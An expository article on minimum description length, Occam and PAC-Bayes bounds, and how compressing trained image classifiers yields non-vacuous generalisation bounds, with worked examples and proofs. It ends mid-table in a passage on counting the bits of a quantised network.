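# Minimum description length and Occam bounds as explanations of neural network generalisation

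## The puzzle of large networks and the idea of description length

Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle, used in statistics and machine learning, that the better a model captures the regularities in some data, the fewer bits it takes to write down the model and the data together. Occam bounds are a related family of theorems. They show that if a model takes few bits to describe compared with the number of training examples, it is unlikely to do much worse on new examples than on the training examples.

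Researchers have used these theorems to try to explain why neural networks predict well. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, usually by stochastic gradient descent, until the outputs match a set of examples. Successful networks often have far more weights than examples. Many of them do well on new data, although by traditional statistical reasoning they should memorise their examples and fail on anything new.

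### Training error, expected error and the gap

Suppose the task is to sort images into classes. The training data are n labelled images, and the usual assumption is that these and all future examples are drawn independently from a single unknown distribution. A classifier's training error is the fraction of the n training examples it misclassifies. Its expected error is the probability that it misclassifies a new example. The generalisation gap is the expected error minus the training error. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use the older names "empirical error" for training error and "true risk" for expected error.

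Experimenters can't compute the expected error because they don't know the distribution, so they estimate it on a test set of examples kept out of training. A small gap means only that the training error is close to the expected error, and both can be high. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time on both training images and new ones, so its gap is close to zero.

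### The random-label experiment

The best-known demonstration that large networks are a puzzle comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks. They trained several standard networks on the true labels, then trained them again after replacing every label with one drawn at random from the ten classes. The images, the architecture and the optimiser settings stayed the same. The random labels stayed fixed through training, so a network could memorise them, but it could not learn a rule that would predict the labels of new images.

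These are their accuracies, in per cent, with no explicit measures against overfitting:

| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Alexnet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

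The Inception network has a gap between training and test accuracy of about 14 percentage points on the true labels and about 90 on the random ones. Memorising the random labels was not hard, since it lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without any retuning. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the corrupted share grew.

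The number of parameters cannot explain this, because it is the same in both columns. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. For their version of CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the Inception network has.

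Subtler theories replace the parameter count with the capacity of the model class, which is the set of all functions the network can express by varying its weights. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way using two labels. Another, Rademacher complexity, is the average agreement between random labels of plus or minus one and whichever function in the class fits them best. Zhang and colleagues point out that this definition closely matches their experiment. A class whose networks can fit random labels perfectly has a Rademacher complexity near 1, the maximum, so the resulting bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100%. Any bound that depends only on the class and the training images has a similar problem. Both Inception networks belong to the same class and trained on the same images,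 so such a bound must allow for the 90-point gap of the network trained on random labels, even when it is applied to the network that learned the true labels.

The capacity of the part of the class that gradient descent can reach does not explain generalisation either. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue from the experiment that if this part were simple, training on random labels would have got stuck at a high training error. Uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's output shifts when one example changes, cannot explain it because it does not depend on the labels. Explicit regularisation, which pushes training towards simpler solutions, helps only a little. Random cropping and a penalty on large weights raise the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes from the same experiment that a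 proof that training converges does not explain generalisation, because training converges on random labels too.

These results are consistent with the classical theorems, which guarantee generalisation only under conditions that these networks don't meet. The theorems don't predict failure when those conditions are unmet. The experiment also doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the particular trained network, or on how it fits the particular data. Any such explanation needs a quantity that is small for the network trained on true labels and large for the one trained on random labels. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the field still lacked "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple", and description length is a candidate for that measure.

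### Codes, and why they are probabilities

A code assigns each object in a set a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s from which a receiver can recover the object. The object's description length is the number of bits in its codeword. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives an example in which a is coded as 0, b as 10 and c as 01. A receiver can decode each codeword by itself, but cannot tell whether 010 means a then b, or c then a, because 0 is also the beginning of 01. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split any message from left to right without separators.

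Prefix codes cannot make everything short. Kraft's inequality gives the exact limit: a prefix code with lengths L₁, L₂, and so on exists if and only if

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … ≤ 1.

The inequality holds because a fraction 2^(−L) of all infinite strings of 0s and 1s begin with a given codeword of length L. In a prefix code, no string begins with two different codewords, so these fractions add up to at most 1. Conversely, if the lengths satisfy the inequality, one can build a prefix code by choosing codewords from shortest to longest, since there will always be a string available for the next codeword.

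Numbers that are positive and add up to at most 1 are probabilities, or nearly so (a sum below 1 just means that some codewords go unused). A prefix code for models is therefore the same thing as a prior, a probability distribution over models fixed before anyone sees the training data. A model with prior probability P costs log₂(1/P) bits. With four models it looks like this:

| Model | Prior probability | Codeword | Bits |
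|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The shares add up to exactly 1, so shortening the codeword for D means lengthening another. When the probabilities are not powers of one half, rounding codeword lengths up to whole bits adds less than one bit to each, which most authors ignore. A uniform prior over M models assigns each a code length of log₂ M bits. The prior need not represent anyone's beliefs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the equivalence in the other direction, interpreting a measure of complexity as a prior.

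It matters a great deal whether the code is chosen before or after the data are seen. Grünwald notes that once the data are in, anyone can design a code that gives them the codeword 1. If the code is fixed beforehand, there are too few short codewords for most strings to get one. Among equally likely strings of a given length, at most a fraction 2^(−k) can have descriptions more than k bits shorter than the string itself. The probability of saving more than 20 bits on purely random data is therefore below one in a million.

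In the random-label experiment, each label is drawn at random from ten classes and carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the 50,000 labels carry about 166,000 bits. A receiver who already has the images can recover every label from a network that fits them all. Describing that network therefore almost certainly takes about 166,000 bits or more in any code fixed in advance. This lower bound does not apply to a network trained on the true labels, but measurement is needed to find out whether that network has a short description. Listing the weights will not reveal one, because at 32 bits per weight the small Inception network takes nearly 53 million bits, whichever labels it learned.

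### Two-part codes

The oldest form of MDL turns description length into a way of choosing among models. To send data D, the sender first describes a model H and then describes the data with the model's help. The rule is to choose the H with the smallest total

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits for the model and L(D|H) the number of bits for the data given the model.

Suppose a sender has 1,000 emails, each marked as spam or not, and must send the marks to a receiver who already has the emails. Rule A takes 20 bits to state and gets 100 emails wrong. Rule B takes 400 bits and gets 20 wrong. After stating the rule, the sender uses 10 bits to give the number of exceptions and further bits to identify which emails they are. Identifying them takes about 464 bits for A, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 100 emails from 1,000, and about 138 bits for B. The totals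 are 494 bits for A and 548 for B, compared with 1,000 bits for sending the marks without a rule. MDL selects A because its total is smaller, even though B makes a fifth as many mistakes.

With 10,000 emails and the same error rates, the totals become about 4,718 bits for A and 1,823 for B, so the choice switches to B. The totals are equal at a little under 1,200 emails. The preference for simple models therefore weakens as data accumulate, and a complicated model is chosen once its accuracy saves more bits than its extra length adds.

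Many models output probabilities instead of bare decisions. For these models, L(D|H) is log₂(1/P(D|H)), the length in bits of the data under the code that matches the model's predictions. Because a code for models is equivalent to a prior over them, minimising the total length L(H) + L(D|H) is the same as maximising P(H) × P(D|H), which gives the model with the highest posterior probability.

### Kolmogorov complexity

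All these lengths depend on the choice of code. A natural choice is the most general code, in which the codewords are computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and halts. A 10,000-bit string that repeats 0001 has very low complexity, since a one-line loop prints it. The results of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string of results itself.

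The definition depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program in one language can be turned into a program in a second language by putting in front of it an interpreter for the first language, written in the second. An object's complexities in the two languages therefore differ by at most the length of an interpreter, however long the object is. This constant hardly matters for very long objects, but with a modest amount of data it can outweigh everything else, and which of two models counts as simpler may then depend on the language.

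A second obstacle is that no algorithm finds the shortest program for every input. But any particular compression gives an upper limit on the shortest program's length, and in practice people work with restricted codes whose lengths they can compute. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), a paper on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, likewise defines an object's complexity under any code as the length of the shortest string that decodes to it.

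### Where the idea came from

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned each sequence of symbols a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, print it. Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently arrived at the same notion of complexity. Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, started from the practical problem of sorting things such as fur seals into classes. They proposed that the best classification is the one that gives the shortest record of all the measurements, counting the description of the classes, and they saw that the description of the classes acts as a prior. Their approach became known as minimum message length, and according to Grünwald, Wallace developed it without knowing of Kolmogorov complexity. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling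 by Shortest Data Description*, applied the principle to time series, where minimising the length determines both the number of parameters in a model and their values. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth connected the idea to learning theory in *Occam's razor* (1987). They proved that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is also an efficient learning algorithm under Leslie Valiant's definition, which requires a low error on new examples with high probability.

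### A rule and a theorem

Two different ideas are now called Occam's razor. The first, from Rissanen and Wallace, is to choose the available model that gives the shortest total description. Grünwald insists that this is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false, and that it does not rest on a belief that the world is simple. Rissanen's version does not even assume that the data came from some true distribution. In the email example, the rule selects A but does not estimate how many of the next thousand emails A will get wrong.

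The second claim, which descends from the 1987 paper, is a theorem about that figure. It does assume that training and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, it limits the generalisation gap however the model was found. Ordinary training does not set out to minimise L(H) + L(D|H), so justifying that rule would explain little about the networks that gradient descent produces. The theorem still limits a network's generalisation gap if the code was fixed before anyone saw the training data and gives that network a short codeword.

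## How a short description limits test error

The Occam bound turns description length into a limit on the generalisation gap. Fix a prior before drawing the n training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, every model satisfies

expected error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where L is the model's description length in bits and δ is a small failure probability, such as 0.01, that the user of the bound chooses. The factor ln 2, about 0.693, converts bits into nats, units of about 1.44 bits that suit natural logarithms. The proof starts with a single model and then extends the result to all models at once.

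### One model fixed in advance

Suppose someone picks a model before seeing any data. Each training example is then like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability p, the model's expected error. The training error p̂ is the fraction of the n tosses that land on "wrong". By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that p̂ underestimates p by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²).

*PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (van Erven, 2014) derives the bound from Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative reaches a threshold with probability at most its average divided by the threshold. The derivation applies this to e^(ηn(p − p̂)), where η is any positive number. This quantity reaches e^(ηnε) exactly when the training error p̂ is below p by at least ε. Because the examples are independent, the quantity's average is a product of n equal factors, one per example. Each example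 contributes an error between 0 and 1, so each factor is at most e^(η²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. The probability that p − p̂ reaches ε is therefore at most e^(nη²/8 − ηnε). This is smallest at η = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

Setting that probability to δ gives ε = √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the expected error exceeds the training error by at most 0.68 percentage points. The same calculation justifies estimating a finished network's error on a test set, with n as the number of test examples.

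### Splitting the failure budget

Training selects a network because it does well on the training examples, so its low training error may be partly luck. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) gives an extreme case. A learner must predict from the ID number of each of 2n students whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The available models are all 2^(2n) ways of assigning "even" or "odd" to the IDs. After seeing n students, the learner can pick a model with no training errors. But at least half the students remain unseen, and the model does no better than chance on them, so its expected error is at least 25%.

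The remedy is to make Hoeffding's inequality hold for every model at once. Seldin treats δ as a "confidence budget" to divide among the models. Give model h the share P(h), its prior probability, so that its own permitted failure probability is δP(h). Hoeffding's inequality, with δP(h) in place of δ, then shows that the expected error of h exceeds its training error by more than

√(ln(1/(δP(h))) / 2n)

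with probability at most δP(h). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability that any model at all exceeds its limit is therefore at most the sum of δP(h) over all models, which is at most δ because the prior adds up to at most 1. Finally, a model of length L has prior probability 2^(−L), so ln(1/(δP(h))) equals L ln 2 + ln(1/δ). That completes the proof.

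With δ = 0.01, models A, B, C and D from the earlier table of codewords get shares of 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and 0.125%. With 1,000 examples, their gaps are limited to 5.1, 5.5, 5.8 and 5.8 percentage points. Each extra bit halves a model's share but widens its limit only slightly. Lowering δ also shrinks the shares, and going from one in a hundred to one in a million widens the limits only as much as about 13 extra bits of description would.

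The limits hold for all models at once, so they apply however training arrived at the one it returned. The lengths must come from a prefix code, because otherwise the shares could add up to more than the budget. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), which applies the same argument to language models, shows that adding 2 log₂ L + 1 bits to each L-bit description turns any code into a prefix code. For a 10,000-bit description, that is about 28 extra bits.

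### Models with no training errors

An error-free record is especially strong evidence of a low expected error, but Hoeffding's inequality does not take this into account. A model with an expected error of 5% has only a 0.6% chance of getting all 100 examples right, since 0.95^100 ≈ 0.006. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that this chance is at most 61%.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* includes a proof of the sharper result. A fixed model with expected error p makes no mistakes on n independent examples with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). If p is greater than (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, that probability is below δ × 2^(−L). Adding up over all models and applying Kraft's inequality again gives at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model with zero training error satisfies

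expected error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

This version is called faster because its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Four times as many examples cut this limit to a quarter, but only halve the limit in the general version.

Networks with a few training errors fall in between. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, proves a bound with an adjustable parameter. At the parameter's best value, a model with training error e has an expected error of at most

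e + x + √(x² + 2ex), where x = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this formula gives an upper bound of 4.6% on the expected error of a 1,000-bit model with 1% training error. The general formula gives 9.4%.

### What 50,000 examples allow

For a training set the size of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.01, the two main versions of the bound give these limits:

| Description length in bits | Limit on the gap, any training error | Limit on expected error, zero training error |
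|---|---|---|
| 354 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 3,600 | 15.8% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| 32,000,000 | 1,489% | 44,361% |

To guarantee a gap of 5 percentage points, the general version allows about one bit of description for every 141 examples. The zero-error version allows about one bit for every 14. (Above about 36,000 bits the general version gives the lower limit of the two, but by then both exceed 50%.)

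The last row is a network of one million weights stored at 32 bits each. McAllester notes that d weights of b bits each take bd bits to describe under a uniform prior over all possible settings, which here means 32 million bits. The resulting limit of 1,489% is vacuous because the gap can't exceed 100 percentage points. The general limit would fall below 100% only if the description were under about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes), or 0.14 bits per weight.

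McAllester also describes a different code that can help when most of a network's weights are zero. It records the number of non-zero weights, then the position and value of each. With a million possible positions, each non-zero weight takes about 52 bits, so 354 bits are enough for six of them.

### From one model to a distribution

The Occam bound grows with the length of the description needed to specify one exact model. If weights are real numbers, that length is infinite, because a continuous prior gives every exact setting a probability of zero. With finite precision, the length is finite but still longer than necessary when many neighbouring settings behave alike. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid both problems by applying to a distribution over models, called the posterior and written Q, which may depend on the training data in any way. A new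 model, drawn at random from Q, classifies each image.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give McAllester's original bound in this form. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

average expected error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)).

Both averages are over models drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) under Q. If Q puts all its probability on one model, this equals ln(1/P(h)), or L ln 2, and the bound is almost the same as the Occam bound. For 50,000 examples, the additional ln n + 2 is equivalent to 18.5 more bits of description length.

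KL divergence also stays finite for continuous weights. Suppose the prior draws every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q has the same spread but is centred on the trained weights. McAllester shows that the KL divergence is then half the sum of the squared trained weights, however many digits those weights have.

The proof needs a substitute for the union bound, which works only for a countable list of models. The substitute is the change-of-measure inequality. For any function f of the model,

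average of f under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^f under P).

To derive it, we write f as ln(Q/P) + ln(e^f × P/Q) and average both parts under Q. The average of the first part is the KL divergence. The average of the second is at most the logarithm of the average of e^f under P, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and averaging e^f × P/Q under Q is the same as averaging e^f under P.

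Now let f be ηn times a model's generalisation gap. The average of e^f under P is a single random number, which depends on the training data but not on Q. Since P does not depend on the data, one can average over possible training sets first, separately for each model, and Hoeffding's lemma limits the result to e^(nη²/8). By Markov's inequality, the number is then at most e^(nη²/8)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Putting this into the change-of-measure inequality and dividing by ηn gives

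average gap ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (ηn) + η/8.

At the best η, the right-hand side is √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/2n), which is the Occam formula with KL divergence in place of L ln 2. But the best η depends on Q, and therefore on the data, whereas the proof requires a fixed η. McAllester's bound avoids the choice of η but adds the extra ln n + 2.

Seldin compares bounds based on the VC dimension to a buffet where customers pay at the entrance for everything on offer, and PAC-Bayes bounds to one where they pay on leaving for what they took. The amount taken corresponds to the KL divergence between the posterior Q and the prior P, which is zero if training leaves the distribution over hypotheses unchanged.

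### Bits back

KL divergence can also be read as a message length. Suppose 1,024 networks perform equally well, each with prior probability 2^(−30). Naming one of them takes 30 bits. Since any of them will do, the sender can let 10 bits of an unrelated message, which has to go to the receiver anyway, determine which network to send. The receiver decodes the network and uses it to decode the training labels. The receiver then repeats the training procedure to find the 1,024 available networks, and recovers the 10 bits from the sender's choice. Subtracting these from the original 30 bits leaves a net length of 20 bits for the network.

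In general, sending a network h takes log₂(1/P(h)) bits, and the receiver gets log₂(1/Q(h)) bits back. The average difference is the KL divergence in bits. Lotfi and colleagues use this bits-back argument to explain why a PAC-Bayes bound can be lower than an Occam bound with the same prior. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also treats the KL term as the code length for sending a sample from Q.

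Naming the whole group in the example would also take 20 bits, because its total prior probability is 1,024 × 2^(−30) = 2^(−20). So a network can count for few bits even when its own codeword is long, provided that many other networks would perform as well. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) applies this to trained networks whose predictions are robust to small random changes to the weights. It defines a network's complexity as its compressed size minus the structure that the compression failed to exploit.

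With this saving, the guarantee covers only the average error of networks drawn at random from Q. A particular network, such as the one at the centre of Q, may have a higher error.

### What the theorems require

Both kinds of bound need a prior chosen without looking at the training data. Otherwise Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, because each model's failure probability would depend on the sample. If a researcher gave a network trained on random labels a one-bit codeword after the fact, the formula would limit the gap between its training and test error to 0.73 percentage points, when the true gap is about 90. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) discusses the same move for a learning rule that trades fit against simplicity, and replies that before the data arrived, nothing made this particular model likely to fit. A researcher may still tune settings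 on the training data if the description records the choice. Lotfi and colleagues do this, and it adds only a few bits.

Examples must also be independent. A dataset of 50,000 images made up of 5,000 distinct ones, each appearing ten times, holds no more evidence than the 5,000 alone. The 354-bit model's limit is then 15.8%, and the 5% obtained by entering n = 50,000 into the formula is not a valid guarantee.

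The bound applies only if new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter, which breaks this condition. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* describes a subtler case, in which a model may learn to copy a number that appears earlier in a worked solution and happens to equal the answer throughout the training distribution. The bound correctly predicts few errors on problems from that distribution, but it does not limit errors on problems where the number and the answer differ.

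The last requirement is a bounded loss, meaning no single example can count for more than a fixed amount. Classification error is bounded because each example counts as 0 or 1. Without a bound, a sample can miss rare but very large losses. If a model loses a billion points on one example in a million and nothing on the rest, its expected loss is 1,000 points per example, yet a sample of 50,000 shows no loss about 95% of the time. McAllester caps the loss at some maximum. The guarantee then applies only to the capped loss, and in the Hoeffding version the limit on the gap grows in proportion to the cap. This matters for language models, whose usual loss has no upper limit.

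Even when every condition holds, the 99% probability applies to the random draw of the training set, before anyone has seen it. Sterkenburg points out that it does not directly give the probability that a particular trained network has a small gap. Drawing a conclusion about that network takes a further step, such as reasoning that either its gap is small or something very unusual happened, and then dismissing the unusual event.

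### Any prior will do

The proofs use only two facts about the prior: it adds up to at most 1, and it does not depend on the training data. They do not require short models to be more likely to be true than long ones. McAllester writes that there is "no assumed relationship" between the learner's prior and the distribution that produces the examples. A code chosen in advance could give a complicated million-weight network a single bit and every simple rule thousands. The theorem would still hold, and the complicated network would have the tight limit on test error. Sterkenburg quotes a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, who conclude that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

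A short description limits test error because few models can have one. At most 2^k models can have codewords of k bits or fewer, so it is unlikely that any of them will fit a large sample by luck. This argument does not assume that simpler models are more likely to be correct. If the prior is badly chosen, the limit still holds, but the trained network gets a long codeword and the limit is too high to be useful.

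An assumption about simplicity is needed only to conclude that a short, accurate model exists. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* includes a theorem with such an assumption. If the rule that produces the labels has a k-bit description, a learner that always picks the shortest model consistent with the data has an expected error of at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. The Occam bound gives no such guarantee before training. It applies to whatever network training produces, using that network's description length.

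### Long descriptions

Although a short description guarantees a small gap, a long one doesn't imply a large gap. In the earlier example with 1,000 emails, rule A takes 20 bits and gets 10% wrong, while rule B takes 400 bits and gets 2% wrong. With δ = 0.01, the Occam bound limits A's expected error to 19.6% and B's to 39.5%, but B may still be a much better rule than A.

An untrained network with a million random 32-bit weights has a codeword of 32 million bits under the uniform prior, so its Occam bound is vacuous. But its weights don't depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single model limits the gap between its training and test error to 0.68 percentage points. The codeword is long because it records random choices unrelated to the training examples. The PAC-Bayes bound handles this case correctly because Q equals P, so the KL divergence is zero.

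Trained networks also carry information that has no effect on their gap. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. A list of weights still specifies one order, which takes about 525 bits for 100 units. The union bound adds further slack because it sums failure probabilities as if no two models failed on the same training set. Similar models tend to fail together, so the true chance of any failure may be far below δ.

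The theorem does rule out a large gap together with a short description. The zero-error proof, without the step that replaces (1 − p)^n by e^(−np), shows that outside a fraction δ of training sets, a model with no training errors and expected error p has a description of at least

n log₂(1/(1 − p)) − log₂(1/δ) bits

in any code fixed beforehand. A network that fits 50,000 random labels has an expected error of 90%, so it needs about 166,000 bits, which agrees with the earlier count of the information in the labels. For the small Inception network trained on the true labels, with its test error of 14.25%, the minimum is only about 11,000 bits.

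## Compressing image classifiers by quantising their weights

Listing every weight of a large network makes the Occam bound vacuous, so researchers look for a compressed version that has a much shorter description and classifies the training images nearly as well. The bound then uses the compressed network's training error and applies only to that network, not to the original.

### From weights to bits

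Engineers already had methods for shrinking networks, because large ones would not fit on phones. Pruning sets the least useful weights, usually those smallest in magnitude, to zero and retrains the others to compensate. Quantisation then replaces each remaining weight with the nearest entry in a codebook, a short list of allowed values. With a 16-entry codebook, each weight takes 4 bits instead of 32.

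Entropy coding saves more by giving common entries shorter codewords than rare ones. If four entries occur with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, their codewords average 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for codewords of equal length. This average is the entropy of the frequencies, written H, and no prefix code can achieve a lower average. Arithmetic coding encodes the whole list of weights as one long codeword. Its length is within about 2 bits of the list's total entropy, even when the frequencies are not powers of one half.

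The receiver also needs the positions of the non-zero weights, the codebook, the frequencies and any setting that the sender chose by looking at the training data. All of these count towards the description length. The architecture and the decoding program add nothing to it if they are fixed in advance.

Zhou and colleagues compressed LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 431,000 weights, after training it on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. They pruned all but 1.5% of the weights and gave each layer a 16-entry codebook. The roughly 6,500 remaining weights, at 4 bits each, take up 3.2 KB, counting 1 KB as 8,192 bits. The full description took up 8.1 KB, so more than half of it encoded the weights' positions and the codebooks.

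### The first compression bounds

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) asked what makes a trained network compressible. Suppose a copy of the network has q parameters, each taking one of r values, and reproduces the original's outputs to within γ on all n training images. Their theorem bounds the copy's expected error by the original's training error plus a constant times √(q log r / n). The training error here includes images classified correctly by a margin of less than γ. The copy's description length under a uniform code is q log₂ r bits, so this is a form of the Occam bound.

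Their compression method uses random matrices of +1s and −1s, drawn before anyone sees the training data. For each layer and each matrix, the sender multiplies the layer's weights by the matrix entry by entry and sends only the sum of the products. The receiver multiplies each matrix by its sum and averages the results to approximate the layer's weights. The matrices add no bits to the message because they do not depend on the data.

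The approximation adds noise to each layer's output, so the copy is accurate only if later layers damp the noise. Arora and colleagues tested this on VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They injected random noise a tenth the size of a layer's input, and its effect shrank rapidly through the higher layers. The most important quantity in their bound, the layer cushion, compares the size of a layer's output on real images with the largest output that the size of its weights would allow. A layer with a large cushion passes on real signals much more strongly than random noise, so fewer numbers can describe it.

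The cushion also differs between networks that learned and networks that memorised. Arora and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet, another convolutional network, to 100% training accuracy, one on true labels and the other on shuffled labels. The copy trained on true labels had larger cushions and a validation accuracy of 77.22%, compared with 9.86% for the other copy.

The resulting bound is still vacuous. For the twelfth layer of VGG-19, the method reduces about 2.4 million weights to an effective 22,735, just under 1%. But for the sixth layer the formula gives 3.5 million, almost six times the number of weights in the layer. Even if the true count is used wherever it is lower than the formula's, the seven layers that Arora and colleagues list add up to about 830,000 parameters, far too many for 50,000 images. The calculation also leaves out factors for depth, some logarithms and the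 constants. Arora and colleagues claimed only that the bound is orders of magnitude lower than earlier bounds of its kind. The bound covers only the compressed copy, although Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021) later extended it to the original network in *Compression Implies Generalization*.

Zhou and colleagues used a more direct method, running existing compression software and counting the bits. For LeNet-5, the bits-back saving reduced the count from 8.1 KB to 6.2 KB, which gave an upper bound of 46% on the error rate, with 95% confidence.

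The ImageNet experiment used MobileNet, a network designed for phones. Pruning removed 67% of its weights, and the pruned network misclassified 40% of validation images. The remaining weights were quantised with codebooks of 5 or 6 bits. The compressed network's description took 452 KB, or 350 KB after the bits-back saving, which requires small random changes to the weights. With these changes, the network misclassified 35% of its training images, and the bound on its expected error was 96.5%. This was the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, where guessing at random among the 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time.

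A description of 350 KB is about 2.2 bits per training image, for which the general Occam formula gives an error limit of 123%. Zhou and colleagues got below 100% with Olivier Catoni's version of the PAC-Bayes bound, which is tighter for long descriptions. When there are no training errors, it limits the expected error to about 1 − 2^(−L/n), which stays below 100% however large L is. They estimated that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would have a sharp bound if someone could compress it to 30 KB.

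They also pruned networks trained on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. Every network kept almost all its training accuracy after half its weights were removed, even when all the labels were random. With heavier pruning, the networks trained on more random labels lost accuracy sooner. Keeping accuracy after moderate pruning is weak evidence that a network has learned a rule, because half the weights of a large network can still store the labels.

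### Training in a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues avoid the cost of recording positions by restricting the network before they train it. They write its D weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and w is a list of d numbers. Training changes only w. The receiver can regenerate θ₀ and P from a random seed chosen in advance, so the sender transmits only w.

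With d = 1,000, training can still change all 431,000 weights of LeNet-5, but only in combinations of 1,000 fixed directions, so it cannot reach almost all settings of the weights. The method works only if good settings are common enough for a random subspace of modest dimension to pass close to one. Li and colleagues had used the same construction in 2018 to measure a task's difficulty by finding the smallest d at which training still succeeds.

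For a network with a million weights and d = 10,000, an ordinary random matrix P would have 10 billion entries. Lotfi and colleagues build P from two matrices of 1,000 by 100 entries, multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. This requires only 200,000 random numbers, and the network trains about as well. When they train from scratch, they add a second random matrix that affects only the normalisation layers and the final layer, because changes there have an unusually large effect for the number of weights involved.

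After this first stage of training they quantise w by rounding each entry to the nearest of L levels, then continue training so that the entries and the levels can adapt to each other. But a tiny change to an entry usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the true gradient is zero and cannot guide training. The usual remedy, called the straight-through estimator, is to compute the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. Each level then moves according to the combined gradients of all the entries rounded to it.

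### Counting the bits

The quantised list takes at most

⌈d × H⌉ + L × (16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The first term is the arithmetic code for the d entries, with H the entropy of the level frequencies. Each of the L levels then takes 16 bits for its value and ⌈log₂ d⌉ bits for its frequency. The last 2 bits are the overhead of arithmetic coding.

The settings that Lotfi and colleagues tune add less than 10 bits, because their full grid has 720 combinations: 4 learning rates, 18 values of d, 5 numbers of levels and 2 ways of initialising the levels.

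As an example, take an invented network with 20,000 weights, trained in a subspace with d = 200 and quantised to four levels. If the levels occur with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, H is 1.75 bits, and the description is as follows:

| Part of the description | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Entries of w | 200 × 1.75 | 350 |
| Levels and their frequencies | 4 × (16 + 8) | 96 |
| Arithmetic coding overhead | | 2 |
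| Choice among 16 combinations of settings | log₂ 16 | 4 |
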